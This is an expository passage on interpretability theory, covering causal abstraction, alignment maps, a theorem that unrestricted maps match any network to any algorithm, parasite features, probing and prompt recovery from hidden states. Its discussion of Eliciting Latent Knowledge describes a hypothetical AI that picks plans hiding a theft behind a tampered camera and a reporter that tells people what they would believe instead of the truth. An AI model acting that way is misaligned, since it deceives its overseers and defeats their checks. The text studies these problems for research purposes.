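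To match the network to M, we assign h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. Each of B₁ and B₂ is 1 when its two activations are equal. We let C be 1 when Y is 0, and ignore the second layer. For example, with 1000 as the base, we copy h₃ and h₄ from a run on 0010. The first layer becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, so Y falls from 0.01 to 0 and the answer changes to "alike". In M, the same intervention sets B₂ to 0 while B₁ is already 0, so C becomes 1. The network and M agree here and for every other base and source, because the second layer depends only on h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄.

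The network and the algorithm would not agree if we could set activations to any value. Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ to 0.5 on the input 0000. They are equal, so B₁ should be 1 and the answer should be "alike". But their sum is 1, as it would be for a pair that differs, and Y is 0.01. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues exclude such cases by assigning a value of the algorithm only to activations that some input actually produces. Interventions that put the network into states it never reaches by itself therefore do not count against the match.

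### Finding the right rotation

Somebody built this network by hand and gave each variable its own units. Training gives no such guarantee. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a tiny network that computes AND for two inputs:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The answer is "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. For the input (1, 1) the sum is 1.88, and for every other input it is at most 1.28, so the network is always right.

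The natural algorithm has one variable for each input, and we might match these variables to h₁ and h₂. If we run the network on (0, 1) but copy in h₁ from a run on (1, 1), the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is "no". In the algorithm, both variables are now 1, so the answer should be "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm requires. There are 16 combinations of base and source for the first unit, and the one above is the only failure, so the accuracy is 15/16, or 94 per cent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the correct answer is "no" in 12 of the 16 cases, so a network that always answered "no" would score 75 per cent.

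The match fails because each unit mixes the two inputs. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, so the network has simply turned its inputs through that angle. If we turn the activations back, we get two new coordinates,

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂,

up to rounding. Now we can swap y₁ between runs, turn the result back into activations and let the network finish. With the same base and source, the coordinates become (1, 1), the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "yes". All 16 swaps now succeed. An invertible function like this rotation, which re-describes the activations before we match them to an algorithm, is an alignment map.

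Nobody can guess the rotation in a network with hundreds of units per layer, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it with a method called distributed alignment search. The researcher picks an algorithm, a layer and the number of rotated coordinates for each variable. The method then repeatedly chooses a base and one or more sources, rotates their activations, replaces the base's chosen coordinates with those from the sources, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. It compares the output with the algorithm's output after the same intervention and adjusts the rotation slightly to reduce the mismatch, leaving the network's weights unchanged.

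The team trained a three-layer network on the task with two pairs, representing each object as a random list of numbers. In the best configuration, the learned rotation of the first layer reached 100 per cent accuracy for M. A search through groups of individual units reached 60 per cent, and the alignment to individual units closest to the learned rotation reached 73 per cent. For a different algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed close to chance, which is 50 per cent. The method therefore does not match this network to every algorithm that solves the task.

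These figures come from the same data the researchers used to learn the rotations, and each is the best of three attempts, so they are somewhat biased upward. The researchers also tried the method on untrained networks that answered at chance. The search did not raise accuracy in small networks, but it did when the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-number input. They take this as a check that the method can't construct entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The results also show that enough random structure can make a network look more like an algorithm it was never trained to carry out.

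A second experiment bears more directly on knowledge. The team took BERT, a language model, and trained it further to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". The trained network perfectly matched an algorithm with a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But a further rotation split the activations matched to that variable almost perfectly into one part for each word. BERT was storing the two words and had not yet computed the relation between them, rather like Flint's data recorder. The corresponding split failed in the network for the two pairs, so that network does seem to store the result of the comparison.

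### A circuit that never compares the second pair

An alignment map need not be a rotation. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate how far re-description can go with a circuit they call M*. It has the same inputs as M, but different intermediate variables:

D₁ = 1 if A₁ = A₂, and 0 otherwise

D₂ = 1 if the two pairs are alike, and 0 otherwise

C = D₂

D₂ takes all four inputs and produces the final answer in one step. No variable in M* records whether the second pair matches, and C does not depend on D₁.

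The map keeps D₁ as B₁ and defines B₂ as XNOR(D₁, D₂). This is invertible, because anyone who knows B₁ and B₂ can recover D₂ as XNOR(B₁, B₂). The truth table needs only four rows, since everything depends on whether each pair matches:

| Example input | D₁ | D₂ | XNOR(D₁, D₂) | B₂ in M | C in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
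| 1010 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The fourth and fifth columns agree, so the re-described circuit goes through the same values as M.

M* also responds to interventions as M does, if we translate them. To set B₁ to 1 in M*, we fix D₁ at 1 and give D₂ a new rule, XNOR(A₃, A₄). To set B₁ to 0, we fix D₁ at 0 and give D₂ the rule XOR(A₃, A₄). To set B₂ to 1, we make D₂ copy D₁. Each of these changes rewrites part of the circuit, whereas the interventions on the ReLU network only replaced one value with another. In the first two cases, the new rule for D₂ compares A₃ with A₄, which M* never did.

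### Implementation relative to a class of maps

Geiger, Harding and Icard call an algorithm an abstraction-under-translation of a system if it is a constructive abstraction of the system after some invertible re-description. They first propose this as a necessary condition for implementation, under the slogan "No Computation without Abstraction", and later say they are inclined to accept it as an analysis of implementation. Either way, the result depends on which re-descriptions we permit. The trained network does not implement M if we permit none, but it does if we permit rotations. If we permit every invertible map, M* implements M too.

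The three philosophers admit that many people will feel strongly that M* does not implement M, and they trace this feeling to intuitions about good explanation. If a child solved the task by M*, we would not want to explain her success by saying that she represents whether the two faces match. They keep the broad definition because it guarantees control, meaning that somebody with the map can make any change that M allows and know what the system will then do.

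That defence is weaker than it looks for M*, because the person exercising the control also has to supply the missing comparison. As with the stone tablet, the mapping performs computation that the object doesn't.

Allowing only linear maps, such as rotations, would separate the two cases. Suppose D₁ and D₂ were units in a network that answers "alike" when D₂ is greater than 0.5. After any linear re-description, swapping one coordinate gives D₂ a new value f + g, where f depends only on the source and g only on the base. To agree with M, this sum must exceed 0.5 when B₁ and B₂ are both 1 or both 0, but not when they differ. The sums for the two matching cases add up to the same total as the sums for the two mixed cases, so the matching sums cannot both exceed 0.5 unless at least one mixed sum does too.

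Linear maps are also attractive because later parts of a network can easily read information in linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that variables found with linear maps have helped to predict how models handle variants of a task, such as prices in another currency. But allowing only linear maps would exclude some real cases. They cite small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, that learned to repeat lists of symbols. These networks store each symbol in the direction of their activations and its position in the activations' size, and linear maps cannot separate the two. They expect the right restriction to vary with the type of system and the task. Some restriction is necessary for claims of implementation to be informative, because a 2025 theorem shows that under mild assumptions an unrestricted map always exists.

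### Chalmers's parts and Flint's layers

Geiger, Harding and Icard see their account as a more exact version of the idea behind Chalmers's account, that implementation means mirroring causal structure. When each variable has its own units, the two accounts require nearly the same thing. Changing B₁ while leaving B₂ alone creates a joint state, and Chalmers already requires every joint state to lead to the right successor. Causal abstraction adds an experiment that tests whether it does.

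They differ over what counts as a part. Chalmers requires each component to occupy its own region of space, and no region of M* holds B₂ alone, so M* fails his test for M. But if the regions are individual units, the trained network fails too, since no alignment to units came close to 100 per cent. Rotated coordinates overlap in space but can still vary independently, like Sprevak's two signals of different frequencies in one place. We seem to need this looser notion of independence for any network that spreads a variable over many units. But then we have to say which re-descriptions are acceptable, a question that Chalmers's requirement of separate regions was meant to settle.

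Flint's layer condition requires only prediction. If it covers every physical state, it includes interventions that set a whole layer at once, but it does not require that someone could change one item of information in the layer, leave the rest alone and get the appropriate result. M and M* illustrate this omission. Suppose all 16 inputs are equally likely. D₁ and D₂ together hold two bits about the inputs, exactly as B₁ and B₂ do, and one of those bits is whether the second pair matches. Neither D₁ nor D₂ alone holds any information about whether that pair matches. Flint's definition gives the two circuits the same score, although only one of them ever makes the second comparison.

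D₁ holds a full bit about the first pair, so Flint's definition counts it, but it has no influence on the answer. If we match D₁ to B₁ without re-describing anything and copy its value from a run on 1000 into a run on 0000, C remains 1, whereas in M it would become 0. An interchange intervention therefore detects whether the system uses the information, which mutual information does not. Flint cared about what a system can act on, so this looks like an improvement.

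The accuracy measure counts only changes in the outputs that the experimenter checks. Suppose, as Flint feared, that a network holds information its answers do not reveal. If that information has no effect on the answers during the test, swapping it between runs does not change them, and the experiment cannot distinguish a network that holds the information from one that doesn't.

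## Matching any neural network to any algorithm

On Geiger and colleagues' account, whether a network implements an algorithm depends on which alignment maps we permit. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we permit every invertible map, then under five assumptions every neural network implements every algorithm that solves the same task.

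### The theorem and its assumptions

Each layer of the network gets its own map, which turns the layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates. Each variable of the algorithm gets some of these coordinates. The theorem states that there are always maps for which every interchange intervention, on any combination of variables, gives the output that the algorithm gives. It assumes the following:

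1. All possible inputs would fit on a list, though the list may be endless. Texts meet this condition because each is a finite string of symbols, and so do digital images.
2. No layer merges two inputs, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, there are activations from which the rest of the network gives that answer without a tie.
4. The network is large enough. Each variable can have a unit of its own, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one unit left over.
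5. The network solves the task on every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely meet assumption 2, if we treat activations as exact real numbers. Assumption 3 can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow for every word to be a possible top prediction, though earlier work found this to be rare in practice. Sutter and colleagues defend assumption 5 by arguing that nobody would normally study how a network performs a task it cannot perform.

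### How the proof works

The task with two pairs of objects is small enough to show the construction. It has 16 inputs, which we number from 0 to 15 by reading their four digits in binary, so 1000 is input 8. Suppose a network solves the task and has a layer of two units that keeps all 16 inputs distinct. We want to match the network to an algorithm with one intermediate variable, B₁, which records whether the first pair matches. The algorithm's last step combines B₁ with A₃ and A₄.

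We first re-describe the activations that input n produces as the pair (n, n). The first coordinate can stand for B₁ because n determines the whole input, and therefore whether its first pair matches. The second coordinate is left over. If nobody intervenes, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network gives its usual answer, which is correct by assumption 5.

Now take 0000 as the base and 1000 as the source. The swap gives the coordinates (8, 0). No input produces these coordinates, so we may still choose which activations they describe. In the algorithm, B₁ is now 0 while the second pair of the base matches, so the answer should be "not alike". By assumption 3, the rest of the network answers "not alike" for some activations. We pick some that no input produces and assign them the coordinates (8, 0). There are 16 × 16 − 16 = 240 such mixed coordinate pairs. Once we have done the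 same for each, using different activations every time, all swaps give the algorithm's answer.

We can't run out of activations to choose from. The network's calculations are continuous, so if some activations give an answer without a tie, all activations close enough to them give the same answer. This leaves more candidates than even an infinite list could hold, and assumption 1 ensures that all the mixed pairs fit on a list. Assumption 1 also ensures that a single real number can identify any input. In a network with many layers, the left-over coordinate must identify both the input and any swaps in earlier layers, so every layer needs a spare unit.

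The construction doesn't depend on how the network computes its answer. To match the same network to an algorithm whose variable is A₁, the identity of the first object, we only have to change some of the 240 choices. For example, with 0000 as the base and 1100 as the source, copying B₁ leaves the answer at "alike", because the first pair matches in both inputs. Copying A₁ turns the first pair into 10, so the answer becomes "not alike". In both cases, we run the algorithm ourselves to find the right answer and then write it into the map.

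A network that discards information is harder to match. In the hand-built ReLU network from the previous section, the inputs 0000 and 1100 both set all the first-layer units to 0, which violates assumption 2. If we use each of these inputs as a source for the base 0000, the algorithm with the variable A₁ outputs "alike" for one and "not alike" for the other. But the two sources supply identical activations, so the network gives the same output for both under any alignment map and therefore does not implement this algorithm.

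### Putnam's claim about behaviour, with interventions

Putnam claimed that a system implements every automaton that has the same relation between inputs and outputs. Sutter and colleagues' theorem similarly requires that the network already give the right answers. It also relies on something like the input memory that Chalmers described, since a layer that never merges two inputs keeps a complete record of its input. Putnam's proof covered only what the system actually did, but this theorem covers the results of every swap of internal values between runs. Requiring the right results under intervention therefore does not exclude trivial implementations if any re-description of the network's states is allowed.

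Chalmers ruled out such implementations of many-part automata because the records they need soon become too large for any physical object to hold. The theorem avoids this problem because each coordinate is a real number, whose infinitely many digits can hold a record of any length.

A 32-bit number in an actual computer has at most about 4.3 billion values, so a single coordinate cannot distinguish all of the about 10⁴⁷ ten-word texts that a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows. The exact theorem is therefore about idealised networks, although a real network can spread a record of the text over many units. How far the result applies to real networks is partly an empirical question.

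### A small network and three algorithms

Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of alignment map. The simplest searches for the best units without re-describing the activations. The next is a rotation, as in distributed alignment search. The most flexible is a reversible neural network, which can be run backwards exactly and made more powerful by adding or widening layers. The researchers trained each map on one set of swaps and measured interchange intervention accuracy on new ones.

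They first returned to the task with two pairs, representing each object by four random numbers and training a network with three layers of 16 units until it was more than 99 per cent accurate. The theorem does not strictly cover this network, because its inputs can take a continuous range of values and so cannot all be listed.

When the map was a rotation, accuracy was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, both for the algorithm that makes both comparisons and for the one that makes only the first. A researcher might conclude from this drop that the network has finished with these comparisons by the third layer. When the map was a ten-layer reversible network, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so it no longer gave evidence about where the comparisons take place.

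The researchers also tried the map on networks with random weights. When they used the most powerful version to look for both comparisons in the first layer, the best of five attempts exceeded 80 per cent accuracy. As training proceeded, simpler maps also reached high accuracy.

For the algorithm whose variable is the identity of the first object, accuracy stayed near chance (50 per cent) with all three kinds of map. This is consistent with the theorem, which establishes only that a suitable map exists. Training may not find it. Accuracy never exceeded 55 per cent even on the 1,280,000 swaps used for training. With only 1,000 training swaps, the map reached more than 99 per cent on those swaps. It had enough capacity to fit a short list of cases, but not the general rule.

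The researchers also looked for inputs that the network had merged and found none among 1,280,000 samples, but the network had moved inputs that it treats alike very close together. The smallest distance between two sampled inputs was about 0.085 before the first layer and 0.0003 in the third. For inputs with different answers, the smallest distance in the third layer was about 0.09. The activations still encoded the identity of the first object, but a map would have to separate almost identical activations to use it.

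### Networks with a known algorithm

None of these results shows which map is right, because nobody knows which algorithm an ordinary trained network uses. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained networks to use a particular algorithm. The task has three pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the middle pair matches and at least one of the outer pairs does too. One algorithm, And-Or-And, computes two variables:

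P = 1 if the first and middle pairs both match, and 0 otherwise

Q = 1 if the middle and last pairs both match, and 0 otherwise

It answers "yes" if P or Q is 1. The other algorithm, And-Or, computes whether the middle pair matches (R) and whether at least one outer pair matches (S). It answers "yes" if R and S are both 1.

The two always agree on ordinary inputs, but not under interventions. If all three pairs match and we set P to 0, Q is still 1 and the answer remains "yes". If we set R to 0, the answer becomes "no". The researchers trained one network so that half of its second layer's units held P and the other half held Q, and trained another in the same way for R and S. They then looked for both algorithms in the second layer of each network:

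| Network trained to use | Algorithm tested | Accuracy with a rotation | Accuracy with a reversible network |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 75% | close to 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 65% | about 100% |

This is the clearest evidence that the problem affects practice as well as theory. Rotations pointed to the correct algorithm in both networks, while the more flexible map fitted the wrong algorithm about as well as the right one. But the training had placed P and Q, or R and S, in separate units, which favours simple maps. An ordinary network might store its variables differently.

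### Language models that cannot do the task

The second main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies from many stages of training. Sutter and colleagues used models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The task, called indirect object identification, is to complete a short story about two people. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and the text ends "Kristi gave it to", the right continuation is "Juana".

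The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named. The algorithm answers with the other person's name. The researchers aligned this variable with half the coordinates in a middle layer, training each map on a million swaps.

Of the fully trained models, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters could do the task. Yet the reversible map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of all four sizes, which could not do the task at all. It also partly matched the algorithm to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, though less well than to their untrained versions. The researchers suggest that late in training these small models concentrate their activations in few directions, which makes the information harder to extract.

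These cases lie outside the theorem because the networks violate assumption 5. They are possible because the accuracy measure counts only runs that involve a swap. In the toy construction, the network's own behaviour determines the results for the 16 pairs (n, n), but we can choose the results for the 240 mixed pairs. If the network got every ordinary input wrong but satisfied the other assumptions, we could still make all 240 mixed pairs come out right, and a test that used only mixed pairs would show 100 per cent accuracy.

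One safeguard is to require that the network also give the algorithm's answers when nobody intervenes. This would exclude the untrained models but not the networks in the table above, which all solve their task.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

If we allow only linear maps, a good match is informative, but we have to assume that networks store information in a linear form. Allowing any map removes this assumption, but then a match tells us almost nothing about how the network works. Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma.

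The assumption is doubtful in some cases. Sutter and colleagues cite research finding that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Linear methods may still work for the circle, since a rotation can isolate the plane it lies in. The recurrent networks that learned to repeat lists of symbols give a clearer reason to doubt the assumption.

As a compromise, we could allow non-linear maps up to some limit of complexity, but the results for the model with 410 million parameters show why a particular limit is hard to justify. An eight-layer reversible map matched the algorithm almost perfectly both before training began and at every stage of training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect accuracy only later. So whether the untrained model "implements" the algorithm depends on how many layers we allow the map to have. Researchers who train probes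 faced the same trade-off between accuracy and complexity, and did not settle on a rule.

Limiting computation seemed the best repair for Flint's definition. It has the same weakness, but the theorem also strengthens the case for a limit. If a layer never maps two inputs to the same activations, its activations determine the input, so the mutual information between them equals the input's entropy. A transformer with random weights therefore holds as much information about a text as a perfect copy of the text. Without a limit on the computation used to read the activations, an untrained network would count as knowing everything it had been shown, just as Flint's data recorder does.

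Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow. Researchers with reason to think a network stores a feature linearly may use only linear maps. Others have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### Testing on new cases

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare the map in their proof to extreme overfitting because it relies on complete knowledge of the network and every activation the network can produce. The maps they trained did work on new test cases, which overfitting alone would not explain. But in the main language-model experiment, the new test sentences used names that had appeared in training.

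When the researchers trained the maps on one set of names and tested them on a completely different set, even complex maps failed on the untrained model with 410 million parameters. On the fully trained version, the reversible map was still perfect and the rotation was reasonably accurate. Presumably, the map for the untrained model had captured something about particular names, while the map for the trained model had captured something that applies to names in general.

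This result fits the position of Geiger and colleagues, who keep their broad account of implementation but think the question of which mappings to admit is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. They acknowledge that the answer matters for claims about representation. On a common view, an internal state represents something because of its causes and effects within a system, and it takes an algorithm to identify the states with those causes and effects. A system that implements too many algorithms will therefore represent too many things. By the measure used in the main experiment, for example, an untrained Pythia model would represent who gave the mango to whom.

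Testing a map on new names is a better standard than accuracy alone, but someone still has to decide how different the new cases should be. A map might work for new names but fail for passive sentences or another language. Calling such a map partly right is reasonable for an explanation but less satisfactory for a definition of knowledge, because a network would then know something only relative to a set of test cases.

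The change during training is further evidence that training has a real effect. The model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task at around step 3,000, and the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say that because of this they lean towards the view that the model stores the variable linearly, but that they cannot formally justify it. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so even they may have learned part of the task.

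Encodings also do not always become simpler during training. In the task with three pairs, the accuracy of linear maps for And-Or-And in the last two layers rose and then fell, while the reversible maps stayed almost perfectly accurate. The researchers tentatively suggest that the network first stored the variables in a simple form and later in a non-linear one. If so, someone who accepted only simple maps would wrongly conclude that the network had stopped using the algorithm.

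### Linear maps that join unrelated directions

Restricting the maps to linear ones is not a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a linear map can combine two unrelated directions in a network's activations into one new coordinate. One direction distinguishes inputs by some feature, and the other changes the output. Copying the new coordinate from one run to another then carries the difference between the inputs into the direction that controls the output, so the swap appears to reveal a variable that the network never uses.

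In their example, a language model chooses between "is" and "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. We add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no connection to later layers, so the model's behavior does not change. We then test the false claim that the model uses "is" for a man and "are" for a woman.

For example, let g be the added unit's activation, −1 for a man and +1 for a woman. Let n be the activation along the direction that controls the verb, where negative values give "is" and positive values give "are", and suppose n is −0.5 for every singular subject. A 45-degree rotation replaces g and n with g + n and n − g, up to a scaling factor. We can recover n by adding these two and dividing by 2.

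Suppose the base sentence is about a man and the source is about a woman. The sum from the source is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the difference from the base is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Combining them gives n = 0.5, so the verb changes to "are". If the roles are reversed, the sum and the difference are both −1.5, which gives n = −1.5 and the verb "is". Both swaps give the verb that the false claim predicts, although g does not affect the verb in the model itself.

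In this version, a broader test would expose the trick. If the base and source are both about a woman, the swap changes nothing, and the model still continues with "is" where the false claim requires "are". Checking the answers without any swap, as suggested for untrained networks, would also expose it. But such checks can't help when the false algorithm gives the right outputs, as And-Or does in a network trained to use And-Or-And.

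*Parasite Features* also reports such cases in trained models. Using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations, the researchers found spurious features in two tasks, agreement between words in a sentence and adding two-digit numbers. They conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful account of a network.

We might exclude false matches by requiring that a swap leave the network in a state that some input could produce. This would block the construction in the theorem's proof, which uses activations that no input produces, but it would not reliably block parasite features. The model normally uses the direction that controls the verb, and a value of 0.5 could be ordinary for a plural subject.

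It would be better to require that the two directions work independently in the original network, but the paper notes that independence is not easy to define in a deep network. Chalmers separated parts by their regions of space, which does not help here.

### Fixing the blocks in advance

Another way to limit the freedom of alignment maps is to group the coordinates before proposing an algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) studies representations in which each concept corresponds to a block of several coordinates. Methods that learn such blocks often determine each block only as a whole, so two training runs may describe the inside of the same block differently. The paper examines which changes of description preserve the blocks' causal meaning.

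By their theorem, we can change the coordinates within each block in any invertible way, then rearrange their positions, and still preserve every match between blocks and concepts, as long as we keep track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other invertible change destroys at least one match.

If a change of variables mixes blocks, setting an old variable to a fixed value may no longer mean setting a new one to a fixed value. Suppose that the bits x₁ and x₂ are each a block of their own, and replace them with y₁, which is 1 if x₁ and x₂ differ, and y₂ = x₂. Setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁. The same thing happened with the circuit M*, where setting B₂ to 1 required making D₂ copy D₁.

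A match can survive when blocks are mixed. Suppose four bits are split into two blocks of two, and each concept records only whether the two bits in its block differ. Flipping both bits of the first block whenever the third bit is 1 mixes the blocks, but it doesn't change whether the first two bits differ, so the first concept stays the same.

The alignment map in Sutter and colleagues' proof mixes blocks thoroughly, since every new coordinate identifies the whole input. Fixing the blocks beforehand and allowing only the changes that Zaghw and colleagues describe would rule out that map. But their theorem does not specify which blocks to start with. If we started with the coordinates from Sutter and colleagues' construction as blocks, the theorem would protect the coordinates' supposed meaning just as well.

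So how we choose the blocks has to protect against trivial matches. We can get blocks from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a small number of active features. Because its training does not refer to any algorithm, nobody can tailor the features to the algorithm under test. This resembles the earlier proposal to fix one labelling scheme for a physical system before asking what it computes. In a small experiment with artificial data, Zaghw and colleagues transferred interventions between separately trained autoencoders, and the intended effects stayed approximately the same. So such blocks can be stable, but they need not correspond to anything the network uses.

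### Comparing networks without naming an algorithm

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks work in the same way without proposing an algorithm for either. They create a family of variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its performance on the task. Then they check whether a variant's activations resemble those of its own family more closely than those of the other network. A score near 0 means the two families are easy to tell apart, and a score near 1 means they are not.

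They tested the method on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six procedures by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. The average score was 0.43 among the four sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also compared Pythia models with GPT-2, an older family of language models, on indirect object identification. The scores within the two families averaged 0.73 and 0.92, while the score between them was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found that the two families solve the task with different components.

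This method can't match a network to an arbitrary algorithm, because it involves no algorithm. But it doesn't tell us what either network computes, and we still have to choose which maps to allow when comparing activations. Sun and Toneva count two sets of activations as similar to the extent that a linear function can turn each into the other. If any function were allowed, any two networks that give different inputs different activations would count as similar, since each network's activations would determine the other's.

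## What a network can be said to know

Researchers sometimes say that a language model knows a statement is false even though it answers "true". Their evidence is usually a readout, a function that turns the network's activations into an answer to a question. A readout plays the same role in a claim about knowledge as a mapping does in a claim about implementation. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted mappings can match a network to every algorithm for its task, so we should expect to find knowledge almost anywhere if we allow unrestricted readouts.

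### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its main part is a network that takes the camera's first images and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system searches for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. One of these plans might let a thief put a screen in front of the camera and leave with the diamond, and the predicted video would still look perfect. To predict that video, the network presumably had to work out that somebody would tamper with the camera, so it seems to know that the diamond is gone. The problem is how to train it to report what it knows.

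The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, and train it on questions that people can answer with confidence. This may not make it answer honestly when people can't judge, because two very different reporters would do equally well in training. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal picture of events into human terms. A human simulator uses only the videos and the plan to predict what a person who saw them would believe. The two agree whenever people judge correctly, and disagree when the tampering is too good for people to notice.

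The human simulator resembles Chrisley's mapping for the steel ball, because it produces the answers itself and uses almost nothing that the predictor computed in producing the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask whether a penalty during training, such as one on complexity, would favour the direct translator. They test the complexity penalty in a version of the problem set in the Game of Life, where the predictor tracks individual cells but people see only how many cells are on in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. People explain these counts by objects that move or flicker in familiar ways. The direct translator has to contain the exact cell pattern of every object, so its description grows in proportion to the size of the patterns. The human simulator needs only the rules people use, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the penalty favours the human simulator.

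A penalty on computing time looks more promising, since the direct translator can reuse the predictor's work while the human simulator has to start again from the video. This is the same idea as limiting the computation that a mapping may use. But when the predictor is very large, even looking up its results takes time, and the human simulator may be faster if its own reasoning is easy. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether some training set would make the penalty work.

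They also say that they have no formal definition of "know" and do not expect one before somebody solves the problem. Instead, they look for cases in which nobody would seriously doubt that the network knows the better answer, and they rely on human judgment, aided by a list of informal signs of knowledge. The question should be about something real whose effects people roughly understand, the competing answers should differ greatly, and the AI should understand how people use the words. Some feature of the network's computation should also be robustly correlated with the fact, and this correlation should be the reason the network does better at its training task, including on the input in question. The correlation is close to what Flint measured with mutual information, but his definition does not require that it explain the network's better performance.

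### A hidden state that determines the whole prompt

That requirement matters because correlation is easy to find in a language model. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a list of activations, called the hidden state, at each token's position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token, with probability one over the random choice of starting weights.

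The proof treats the squared distance between any two prompts' final hidden states as a function of the weights. If the network's components are smooth enough, this function is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set that a random draw has no chance of hitting. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first possibility by showing how to construct weights that separate the two prompts. They also prove that ordinary training by gradient descent does not move the weights into the set where the distance is zero. Sutter and colleagues had proved a similar result, but only for untrained networks and for the hidden states at all positions together. Weights chosen by hand can still make inputs collide. In the hand-built network for the two pairs of objects, which is not a language model, the first-layer weights pass on only the difference between the members of each pair, so a pair of zeros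 and a pair of ones produce the same activations.

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for exceptions, and found no two prompts with the same final state in about five billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts. They then recovered prompts from hidden states, using the fact that the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. Their method tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for each later token. In GPT-2 Small, a prompt of 20 tokens takes at most about a million trials, because the vocabulary has some 50,000 tokens. The method recovered every token of 100 such prompts, in 28 seconds on average.

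Suppose we ask a network to copy a line containing the number 8,633, the product of the primes 89 and 97. Copying the line does not require the factors. But the final hidden state determines the prompt, so a readout with unlimited computing time could run the network on one prompt after another until it found the one that produces this state. It could then factorise the number and output "89 and 97". The same readout would be right for any other number in the prompt. If we count whatever an unlimited readout can extract, the network knows the prime factors of every number it has ever copied, and would know them even if its weights were random.

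The same reasoning applies to the claim that a model knows a statement is false. Whether "Rome is the capital of France" is false depends on the words and on facts that don't change between prompts. A readout that contained an encyclopedia could recover the sentence from the hidden state and look it up. Its answers would be accurate, but they would show only that the network's hidden states differ for different sentences.

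Reading a network's outputs does not avoid this problem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) extends the theorem to the full list of probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens, so this list also determines the prompt. Both results treat activations and probabilities as exact real numbers, but real networks round them. The final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, consists of 4,096 numbers, or about 131,000 bits at 32 bits each. Specifying one token from the model's vocabulary of roughly 128,000 takes almost 17 bits, so there are more texts of 8,000 tokens than possible final states, and some of these texts must share a state. This limit does little to avoid the problem for short prompts, or when the states at all positions are considered together.

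Computing time matters more. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) notes that recovery has a single correct answer and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues' method needs the states at every position. With only the last position's state, it could not check the tokens one at a time, and there are about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

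### How strong may a probe be?

In practice, most readouts are probes, small functions that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes a strong assumption behind much of this work, that a network represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. The prime factors example shows that this can't be right for probes of unlimited power. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that a probe's score depends on the probe and its training data as well as on the network.

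*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues instead that researchers should always use the best probe they can, because it treats probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information. This implies that the states of a language model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. That is correct as a claim about mutual information, but it means that mutual information can't be used to measure what the network has contributed.

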